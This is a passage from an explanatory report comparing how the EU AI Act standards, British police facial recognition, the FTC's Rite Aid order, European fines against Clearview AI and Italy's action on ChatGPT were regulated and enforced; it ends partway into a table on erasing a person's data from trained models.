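A developer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally adopted for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and covers how developers organise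 their work. The others were still unfinished, so developers of CV tools have no standard for what level of bias is acceptable.

Bias is an unusual subject for product standards because experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use. A toy standard, by contrast, can set a minimum size for parts to prevent choking. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might be a new challenge for standards, and noted that equality and consumer organisations were taking part in the process.

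A civil society group complained that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who writes the standards, don't publish their minutes and don't balance the interests involved, according to IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. This may well be faster, but it gives fewer people a say in choosing a fairness measure.

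The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the case record, which was published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). But she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

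The guidance is late too. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). A draft appeared in May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. Separate guidance on how to carry out the duties is to follow.

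There is less evidence about the national authorities. The amending regulation confirms that member states set them up late, but it doesn't include how many now have staff who could test a CV tool. The European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, discussed enforcement priorities, recent incidents and conformity assessment on 17 September 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload. The agenda is weak evidence of a caseload, and there can be none for high-risk hiring tools before December 2027.

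## Live facial recognition by British police and by Rite Aid stores

The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk AI years before anyone had to follow them, but police in Britain and Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used live facial recognition for years under general laws before courts and regulators decided what those laws required. London's police now report very few false alerts on the street, but British forces also search stored photos with software that a government-commissioned test found to be strongly biased. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said Rite Aid never tested whether its system was accurate, and in 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban.

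### How a watchlist search works

A watchlist is a set of photos of people the police or a shop want to find. Software converts each photo, and each face that passes a camera, into numbers that describe the face, then scores how similar each passing face is to those on the watchlist. If a score reaches the match threshold, officers or staff get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on London's system, Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that the software immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who doesn't match.

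Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. Suppose a wanted man scores 0.66 when he faces the camera and 0.61 when he turns his head, and a stranger who resembles him scores 0.62. At a threshold of 0.60, the system flags the man both times but also flags the stranger. If the threshold is raised to 0.64, the system no longer flags the stranger, but it misses the man whenever he turns his head.

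The size of the watchlist matters too, because the software compares each passer-by with every photo on it. If one comparison has a small chance *p* of producing a false match, and the list has *N* photos, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *Np*

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) measured the accuracy of the police software for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6, the software raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 photos, and for about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both figures imply that the chance of a passer-by falsely matching any one photo, *p*, is about 1 in 60 million. The software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist.

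An error rate of 1 in 6,000 sounds negligible, but most people in a crowd are not on any watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras in each of two places:

| | 50 wanted people pass | 5 wanted people pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts (89%) | About 45 | About 4 |
| False alerts (1 in 6,000) | About 17 | About 17 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 27% | 79% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but in the second, about four in five alerts point to the wrong person. The number of innocent people the police stop for each wanted person they find therefore depends partly on whom they put on the list and where they park the van.

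### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff. He sued over the scanning of his face and lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020).

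The court held that the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as it must be, because the rules gave officers too much discretion. They did not clearly limit who could be put on a watchlist or where the force could use the cameras. Some of the force's watchlists had included people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

The force had also written a data protection impact assessment. A lower court had accepted it, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient because the force had assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to private life. A force that rules out the main harm at the start has no reason to weigh it or plan against it. A careful reader could have found this error in reasoning without any test, whereas the faults that Amsterdam's assessments missed could be measured only in a live pilot.

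The third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy could discriminate. South Wales Police breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court noted that there was no clear evidence of bias, but the force was still required to check.

Bridges lost on proportionality, where the court weighed the technology's potentially great benefits against its minor effect on him. This comparison favoured the police, because the benefits came from scanning an estimated 500,000 faces, while the court counted the effect on only one person. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but imposed no ban or fine, so police could continue using the technology once they had better rules and a test for bias.

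### Testing the live system

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, received Home Office funding for such a test in August 2021. NPL recruited 401 people, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, and sent them through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. It later replayed the footage against about 178,000 police photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people of each sex. Mansfield reports these false alerts:

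| Match threshold | People wrongly matched | Difference between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 and 0.58 | More than at 0.60 | Significantly more Black people |
| 0.60 | 7 | Not statistically significant |
| 0.62 | 1 | Not statistically significant |
| 0.64 | None | None |

Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable at 0.6 and above. The evidence for 0.6 is thin, because seven people are too few to reveal any but a very large difference. The evidence for 0.64 is stronger. None of the 111 Black participants was falsely matched, but the true share could still be as high as about 2.7%, although the test used a list more than ten times the usual size.

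The software also missed younger people more often. At 0.6 it recognised 93% of participants aged 42 and over but only 83% of those under 20, partly because taller people hid some of the teenagers from the camera. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant.

The Met set its match threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 and raised it to 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and early September 2024, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces. *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* (Jones, 2026) gives later figures from the Met's annual review. The system scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 (0.48%) were false, or about one false alert for every 315,000 faces.

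At NPL's estimated rate for a threshold of 0.6, that many faces and the Met's average watchlist would have produced about 800 false alerts. The higher threshold probably explains much of the gap, but the rate on the street was already well below NPL's when the Met was still using 0.6. NPL's estimate is based on a handful of people, so it may have been too high. The police count may also be too low, because an alert counts as false only if someone establishes that it was, which may never happen if an officer loses sight of the person. There is no count of the wanted people whom the cameras missed on the street, but raising the threshold will have increased that number.

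Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's review concerned Black people. If 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight or more would happen by chance only about once in 80 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless a very large share of passers-by were Black.

This may not contradict NPL's result, because NPL used a balanced watchlist and the Met's may not be balanced. People are mostly mistaken for others who look like them. If a watchlist has twice as many photos of Black people as of White people, a Black passer-by has roughly twice as many chances of a false match as a White one, even if the software is equally accurate for both groups. The Met could separate the effects of the software, the watchlist and the crowd by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate of who passes its cameras. The absolute risk remains tiny, at eight people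 in more than three million scans.

Other live systems have had the same test. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested, 55 and 63 on that product's scale. NPL (2026) reused the 2022 data, which makes products comparable but means that the evidence that British police systems are fair comes largely from the same 401 faces.

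### A biased search of stored photos

British police also use retrospective facial recognition, which compares a picture of an unknown suspect with stored photos. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, and its search software comes from a different company, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software on about 180,000 photos and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025).

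A false positive here means the software returned a candidate above the threshold even though the person pictured was not in the database.

| | False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

Black women had the worst rate, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate for Black people overall was more than 100 times the rate for White people, which was very low. These gaps are so large that the sample size hardly matters.

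At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it found 91.9% of true matches, compared with 99.9% when it returned the best match with no threshold. Police could therefore remove the disparity in false positives by changing the threshold, but at 0.9 the software missed 13% of the Black people in the database and 2% of the Asian people.

A false match in live facial recognition can lead police to stop a passer-by. When police instead search a database for a suspect's picture, the risk falls not on the suspect but on anyone whose old custody photo is wrongly listed as a possible match. Officers review that list, but the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did not test how well they correct the software's mistakes.

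Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that forces got a corrective measure overturned because it produced fewer potential suspects. Their objection had merit, because a stricter setting does lose some true matches, and it would probably lose more with blurry CCTV stills than with NPL's mostly clear photos. But they put solving more crimes ahead of protecting particular groups from false suspicion, and they did so without telling the public.

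They did not tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, either. The ICO learned of the bias about a week before it responded in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A data protection impact assessment is supposed to change when the known risk changes, but a regulator can't check this if no one tells it about the risk. APCC (2025), the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said the system had gone into use without adequate safeguards and that the lack of known harm was due more to luck than design.

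Part of the problem was that the Home Office had neglected to update its software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the police inspectorate had been asked to examine the matter and was expected to start by the end of March 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a replacement that independent tests had found highly accurate and free of bias. Forces can start using it in 2027, more than a year after the public learned of the fault.

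### The 2026 judgment

A false alert brought the Met's live system back to court. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The officers doubted that they had the right man, and this human review of the alert prevented a wrongful arrest. Thompson still went through a distressing stop, in which the officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

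Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met replaced its policy in September 2024 and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, so the court considered only the new policy. It allows live facial recognition for three purposes: searching crime or missing-person hotspots, protecting major events and infrastructure, and finding a particular person at a location identified by intelligence. An officer must apply in writing and supply data protection, equality and community impact assessments. A more senior officer must refuse if the police could achieve the same aim less intrusively.

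On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld the police policy on live facial recognition in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The court explained that the new rules on whom the police may look for, and where, fix the faults found in *Bridges*.

The dispute over where the Met could use live facial recognition was closer than this suggests. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon is a hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its area for crime or for the rate at which crime is rising, and the police may also use access routes within about 300 metres. Each hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, or about 0.75 with a 300-metre margin on every side. If hotspots were spread evenly, these zones could cover most of London, though real hotspots probably cluster. The claimants had an expert model the coverage, but the judges refused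 to admit the evidence. In their view, the legal test was whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and rules that permit widespread use can still meet that test.

Holgate and Farbey also saw no material change in how intrusive the technology was since Bridges. South Wales Police had used watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, found that the Met's lists averaged 15,537 people over 130 deployments, in which the cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces. On average, police found about nine people per deployment, or 0.06% of those on the list. At a given threshold, a list twenty or more times as long produces proportionately more false alerts. The Met has more than made up for this by using a higher threshold, but it could still lower the threshold again under its policy.

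Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The judges said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, so the court did not have to decide what the eight false alerts on Black people meant. Carlo said the two claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. No appeal ruling appears to have been published by late November.

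### The law the government plans

The police have meanwhile been expanding their use of live facial recognition. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met planned to bring cameras mounted on street furniture to the West End by the end of the year. During a six-month pilot of such cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

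On 4 November 2026 the UK government promised a law on police use of facial recognition that would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and limit live use to places where officers believe wanted people could be. A new watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies.

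These powers would fill gaps in oversight. Bridges had to appeal after losing in a lower court to establish that a force must check for bias, and the ICO had to rely on the police to tell it what they had found. But the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament by 17 November. On that day the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had also seen practice differ between forces, so the Met's low rate of false alerts may not hold elsewhere.

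### What Rite Aid failed to do

Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble. The Record reports that two contractors helped build its database of "persons of interest", which held pictures, names, years of birth and criminal background information. The chain compiled its own watchlist, whereas British police forces draw on custody photos and court records, and Clearview AI copied faces from the web.

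The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) alleges that employees wrongly accused customers because the software had matched them to somebody else. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* lists the failures behind this. Rite Aid did not:

- test the technology's accuracy
- enforce the image quality that the software needed to work properly
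- take reasonable steps to train the employees who acted on alerts
- assess whether the system would harm some groups more because of their race, sex or other traits

These failures make one another worse. A grainy watchlist photo shows less of what distinguishes one face from another, so it can match many strangers. An untrained employee is less likely to notice a false match, and a company that does not test its system will not discover that the photo causes so many alerts.

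The complaint cited thousands of false matches, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use* (2023), and the FTC said the system had unfairly targeted Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* adds that the customers affected were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and that an 11-year-old girl was among those searched. The neighbourhood pattern could come from biased software, from where Rite Aid installed cameras, or from which people its staff put on the list. Testing could have distinguished these causes, but Rite Aid was responsible for all three, and the effect on customers was the same.

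Since 2010, an FTC order had required Rite Aid to make sure its contractors protected personal data. The FTC also alleged that the company did many of its contractor checks orally and had no documents to support them, Security Magazine reports. The case settled without a trial, so no court tested the allegations.

### What the order demanded

The FTC's 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. If Rite Aid later used any system that identifies people by their bodies or faces, it would have to tell customers clearly about the system, investigate their complaints and answer in writing, and delete biometric information within five years. The order also required Rite Aid to run a data security programme, have outsiders assess it, and send the FTC a yearly certificate from its chief executive.

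The British rules contain few equivalents of the duty to answer complaints. That duty is useful because each upheld complaint is a record of a false alert, so a company that investigates complaints learns how often its system is wrong.

Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, about two years into the ban, so the conditions for later systems were never tested in practice at the company.

### How an order to delete a model works

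The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. This requirement is meant to stop companies from continuing to benefit from data they had no right to use.

The requirement to delete whatever was "derived from" Rite Aid's images covers the numbers that describe each enrolled face, which come directly from that person's photo, and any matching model that a contractor trained or adjusted on those images. It doesn't cover a general model that the contractor had trained on other people's faces before working with Rite Aid, so the contractor could presumably go on selling it. In 2021 the FTC had ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete models it had trained on its users' photos. Such an order destroys a valuable product for a company that trains its own models,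 but a shop that buys its software probably loses more from the ban than from the deletion.

It is hard to check whether a company has complied with a deletion order. An inspector can feed the system old photos of people who were on the watchlist. Alerts for those people would show that the company has kept their data, but a lack of alerts wouldn't rule out a copy in a backup or on a contractor's server. It is even harder to find out whether a model was trained on particular photos, because the model doesn't store them in a form that anyone can look up. Statistical tests can suggest that an image was used in training, but they give probabilities and work best with access to the model's inner workings.

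Checking deletion therefore depends in practice on records of which images went into which model, who received copies and when each copy was deleted. A company that did its checks orally may not have such records. The outside assessments in the FTC's summary of the order cover the security programme, which would help to trace copies but would not by itself prove that a model had been deleted. The chief executive's yearly certificate is still the company's own statement, though it puts a named person at risk if it is false.

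It is uncertain how readily the FTC will use this remedy in future. The agency has abandoned disparate impact cases, which would weaken the claims about race and sex in a similar complaint. Most of the case against Rite Aid doesn't depend on that doctrine, because wrongly accusing customers harms them whatever group they belong to.

### The same technology under two regimes

| | London's police | Rite Aid |
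|---|---|---|
| Rules before each use | Published policy, written authorisation, impact assessments | None specific to facial recognition |
| Independent accuracy test | 2023 and later | None, according to the FTC |
| Known false alerts | 10 in 3.1 million scans | Thousands over eight years; number of scans unknown |
| Notice to people scanned | Signs and advance notice online | Required only for later systems |
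| Result of legal action | New rules after Bridges; settlement with one man | Five-year ban; deletion of images and models |

Britain has stronger checks on facial recognition before it is used than the United States, but weaker penalties afterwards. The difference in false alerts between the Met and Rite Aid is too large for better software alone to explain. The Met tests its system, counts its errors and has a threshold it can raise, and a lawsuit against another force pushed it towards doing so. The FTC imposed a far heavier penalty on Rite Aid than any British court has imposed, but only three years after the company had stopped using the system.

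Neither regime covers everyone who uses the technology. The FTC regulates businesses and has no power over police forces. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

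In Britain, facial recognition is less regulated in shops than in policing. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, Page objected that the government's consultation covered only law enforcement, and called for the same standards for police and private cameras in public spaces. There is a good case for this, because an innocent shopper faces much the same accusation from a store guard as from a constable, but the guard has no authorising officer. The government has since promised a separate legal code for businesses, and Webster asked in a statement how anyone will enforce it.

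## Clearview AI and ChatGPT before data protection authorities

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copies photos of faces from across the web, whereas police and shops mostly fill their watchlists with photos from their own records. Clearview sells searches of its collection to police forces and governments. OpenAI also gathered personal data from the web, to train the models behind ChatGPT. Data protection authorities in the EU have fined Clearview more than €95 million and apparently collected none of it. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to change it within about four weeks. The authority later fined OpenAI, but a court annulled the fine.

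### What the law requires of a company that copies data from the web

The GDPR and its British version protect personal data even when anyone can see it online. A company that copies such data needs a legal basis. It can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interest". To use this basis, the company must have a legitimate aim and need the data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim.

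The result of the balancing test depends on what the company does with the data. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, the French authority reasoned that people who post photos do not reasonably expect a company to use them to build a facial recognition system for the police. Vlačihová considers it extremely unlikely that Clearview could pass the test.

Biometric data has stronger protection. A photo counts as biometric data only once software converts the face into numbers that can identify the person. The GDPR bans this processing unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who posts a selfie publishes only the picture, not the numbers that a stranger's software computes from it.

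The company must also tell people that it has their data, give them a copy on request, and erase the data if it has no right to keep it. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom authorities and the public can contact. It would also have to write a data protection impact assessment before processing faces on this scale.

An authority can order a company to stop processing data, delete it or inform the public, and can add a penalty for each day of delay. For a company as small as Clearview, the GDPR's maximum fine for a severe violation is €20 million. The Dutch fine in the table below is larger, presumably because it is the sum of fines for separate violations.

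### Clearview's database and the decisions against it

Clearview's software searches the public web for faces, converts each one into numbers, and stores them with the photo and related data, such as a link to the page. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives the most similar faces with their links, according to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The company claims to have more than 60 billion photos. The privacy group noyb says Walmart and Bank of America once used the service.

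Privacy groups complained to five European authorities in May 2021. The main decisions since then are:

| Authority | Date | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop using UK residents' data and delete it |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop processing biometric data of people in Greece and delete it |
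| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data without a legal basis and delete it |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None; a penalty for ignoring the October order |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations |

The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The French dates come from *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's authorities. France had already told Clearview in December 2021 to stop, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. France's penalty was €100,000 a day, according to SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine*, so the €5.2 million equals 52 days of delay.

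The Dutch authority found that Clearview had breached nearly every duty described above. According to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the company had no legal basis, processed biometric data illegally, did not properly inform people, ignored two requests for access and had no EU representative. Further penalties could reach €5.1 million. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal.

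### Why nobody has collected the fines

Clearview had not paid "a single euro" by April 2025 and appeared to have kept Europeans' data, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. An Italian commissioner confirmed the same month that Italy's fine was unpaid, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. No payment appears to have become public since.

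The GDPR covers foreign companies, but European officials cannot seize their money in the United States. Clearview seems to have no office or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges US courts to enforce a European administrative fine. Greece could not deliver its decision through its New York consulate, which recorded in September 2024 that no company representative had come to receive it. Italy later sought help from the Federal Trade Commission, hoping that a US judge would order Clearview to cooperate once the company had formal notice.

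A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never expected payment and chose the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company. This may discourage other companies that hope to sell in Europe, but it does not help the people whose faces are in the database.

Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no customers or premises in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said the company cannot delete French residents' data because a photo does not show who has French citizenship. Many photos don't, but the duty to delete does not depend on citizenship, and the links Clearview stores would often show where a person lives. Deleting the data of one person who asks is easier still, because the product finds all the photos of a face. Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted some data in a case there.

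Keeping that person out is harder, because the software would collect the same face again from the next website unless Clearview kept the person's biometric data on a list of faces to skip.

### The British case on jurisdiction

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has appealed. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, had no power over Clearview, whose clients were foreign police and government bodies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025.

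British and EU data protection law applies to a foreign company if its processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain or the EU. Suppose a woman in Leeds posts a holiday photo, Clearview copies it, and a police officer in Texas later finds it in a search. Under the Upper Tribunal's ruling, Clearview cannot avoid the law by arguing that it only stores pictures and that any monitoring is done in Texas. Automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can be monitoring, even if no human is watching anyone. And even if only the police monitor her, Clearview's processing is still related to their monitoring.

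The tribunal also held that working for foreign governments does not exempt a private company. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Clearview took all three points to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains how they fit together, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case. If Clearview itself monitors people, it loses. If not, the court must decide whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and only then whether serving foreign states exempts it. Clearview also argued that having to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview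 AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

No judgment appears to have been published by late November. More than four years after the fine, the British courts are still deciding whether the ICO had the power to impose it. If the ICO wins, it will probably have the same trouble collecting the money as the EU authorities, unless Clearview pays voluntarily. The ruling could matter more for foreign companies that do have customers or property in Britain.

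### Pursuing executives and customers

European authorities and campaigners have looked for someone easier to pursue than Clearview itself. In September 2024 the Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told Tech Monitor that directors are liable if they know of a violation and have the authority to stop it but let it continue. The investigation was still open in April 2025.

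In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Some data protection violations are crimes in Austria, which would let prosecutors use EU-wide criminal procedures against individuals. If the complaint succeeds, executives could face arrest when they travel to Europe. Neither effort has a publicly known result.

The Dutch authority has also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and could lead to large fines. This is the most practical of the three approaches, because the authority can collect fines from a Dutch police force or company. It probably helps keep Clearview out of the European market, but it can't protect Europeans from searches by American police.

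### What private lawsuits achieved in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue without waiting for an authority to act and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. At $1,000 each, 100,000 people could claim $100 million, which is a serious threat to a small company with its assets in the United States.

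The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law and settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed not to sell its main database to most private companies nationwide, or to public bodies in Illinois for five years. Banks and shops can no longer search it. The settlement changed Clearview's business more than any European authority is known to have done.

Other lawsuits from around the country ended in a joint settlement in June 2024. Clearview apparently could not afford a large cash payment, so it promised the people in its database a share of the company, as Compliance Week reports. Lawyers estimated that the 23% share could be worth more than $50 million, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). That estimate implies that the whole company was worth about $220 million. Clearview admitted no liability.

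Because they are paid with a share in the company, the people whose photos Clearview collected will get more money if it succeeds in selling searches of those photos. They cannot turn the share into cash until an event such as a sale of the company.

Illinois has had more success against Clearview than Europe has, mainly because Clearview cannot ignore the courts that apply Illinois law. But both settlements left the company free to sell searches to police in other states, and neither gives Europeans a way to get their photos deleted.

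### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU yet. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, and the authority then published conditions for lifting the order.

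OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making several changes:

- It published an explanation, for users and everyone else, of what personal data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data for training.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about them, while stating that it was technically impossible to correct the information.
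- It asked users in Italy to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

These changes helped, especially people who had never used ChatGPT and previously had no obvious way to object. But they did not settle whether OpenAI had been allowed to train its models on people's data.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority decided the ChatGPT case on 2 November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 fault. It ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes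 again* (2025).

OpenAI challenged the decision. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it, along with the campaign, on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only that the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

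An Italian court overturned OpenAI's €15 million fine because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which puts the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment in charge of cross-border cases. OpenAI set up its Irish establishment in 2024, after the events in question but before the Italian data protection authority fined it. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains that the Irish authority was responsible for the case from then on.

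The one-stop shop is sensible because without it a company could face more than two dozen authorities with different views of the same product. It also gives the case to an authority that can collect a fine, since the company has an office in that country. But if the responsible authority depends on where the company has an office when the decision is made, a company under investigation can take the case away from one authority by opening an office in another country. A rule that let an authority finish a case it had properly begun would prevent this.

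The fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). So three years after the block, no such action was in force.

### Why the block worked and the fines did not

The most important difference between the two cases is probably that OpenAI wanted to operate in Italy, while Clearview had no European business to lose. An order to stop takes effect while the legal argument continues, so OpenAI could not wait for the outcome. A company facing a fine keeps operating during the investigation and the appeal, and the authority then has to collect the money.

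OpenAI probably acted quickly more because it worried that other European countries would copy Italy than because of lost Italian sales. Several authorities had begun to look into ChatGPT by mid-April. The company said the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €0.8 million. A four-week block would have cost only a fraction of that.

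The two companies also faced different demands. OpenAI had to add notices, forms and an age check but could keep its models, while Clearview had to delete the photos that make up its product. Blocking ChatGPT might have been much less effective if Italy had insisted that OpenAI retrain its models without Italians' data.

The comparison supports using orders early against companies that want access to an authority's market. But a temporary block cuts off every user before anyone has proved a violation, and an authority that imposes one on weak evidence could do a lot of damage without bearing the consequences.

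### Erasing a person from a trained model

Clearview can find and delete a person's photos, but a language model has no separate record for each person. During training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. A web page about someone slightly changes many of these numbers, as do millions of other pages, and deleting the page afterwards does not undo its effect.

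A developer has three main options:

| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the person's data | Too expensive to repeat for every request |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the existing model to weaken what it learned | May leave traces or damage other knowledge |
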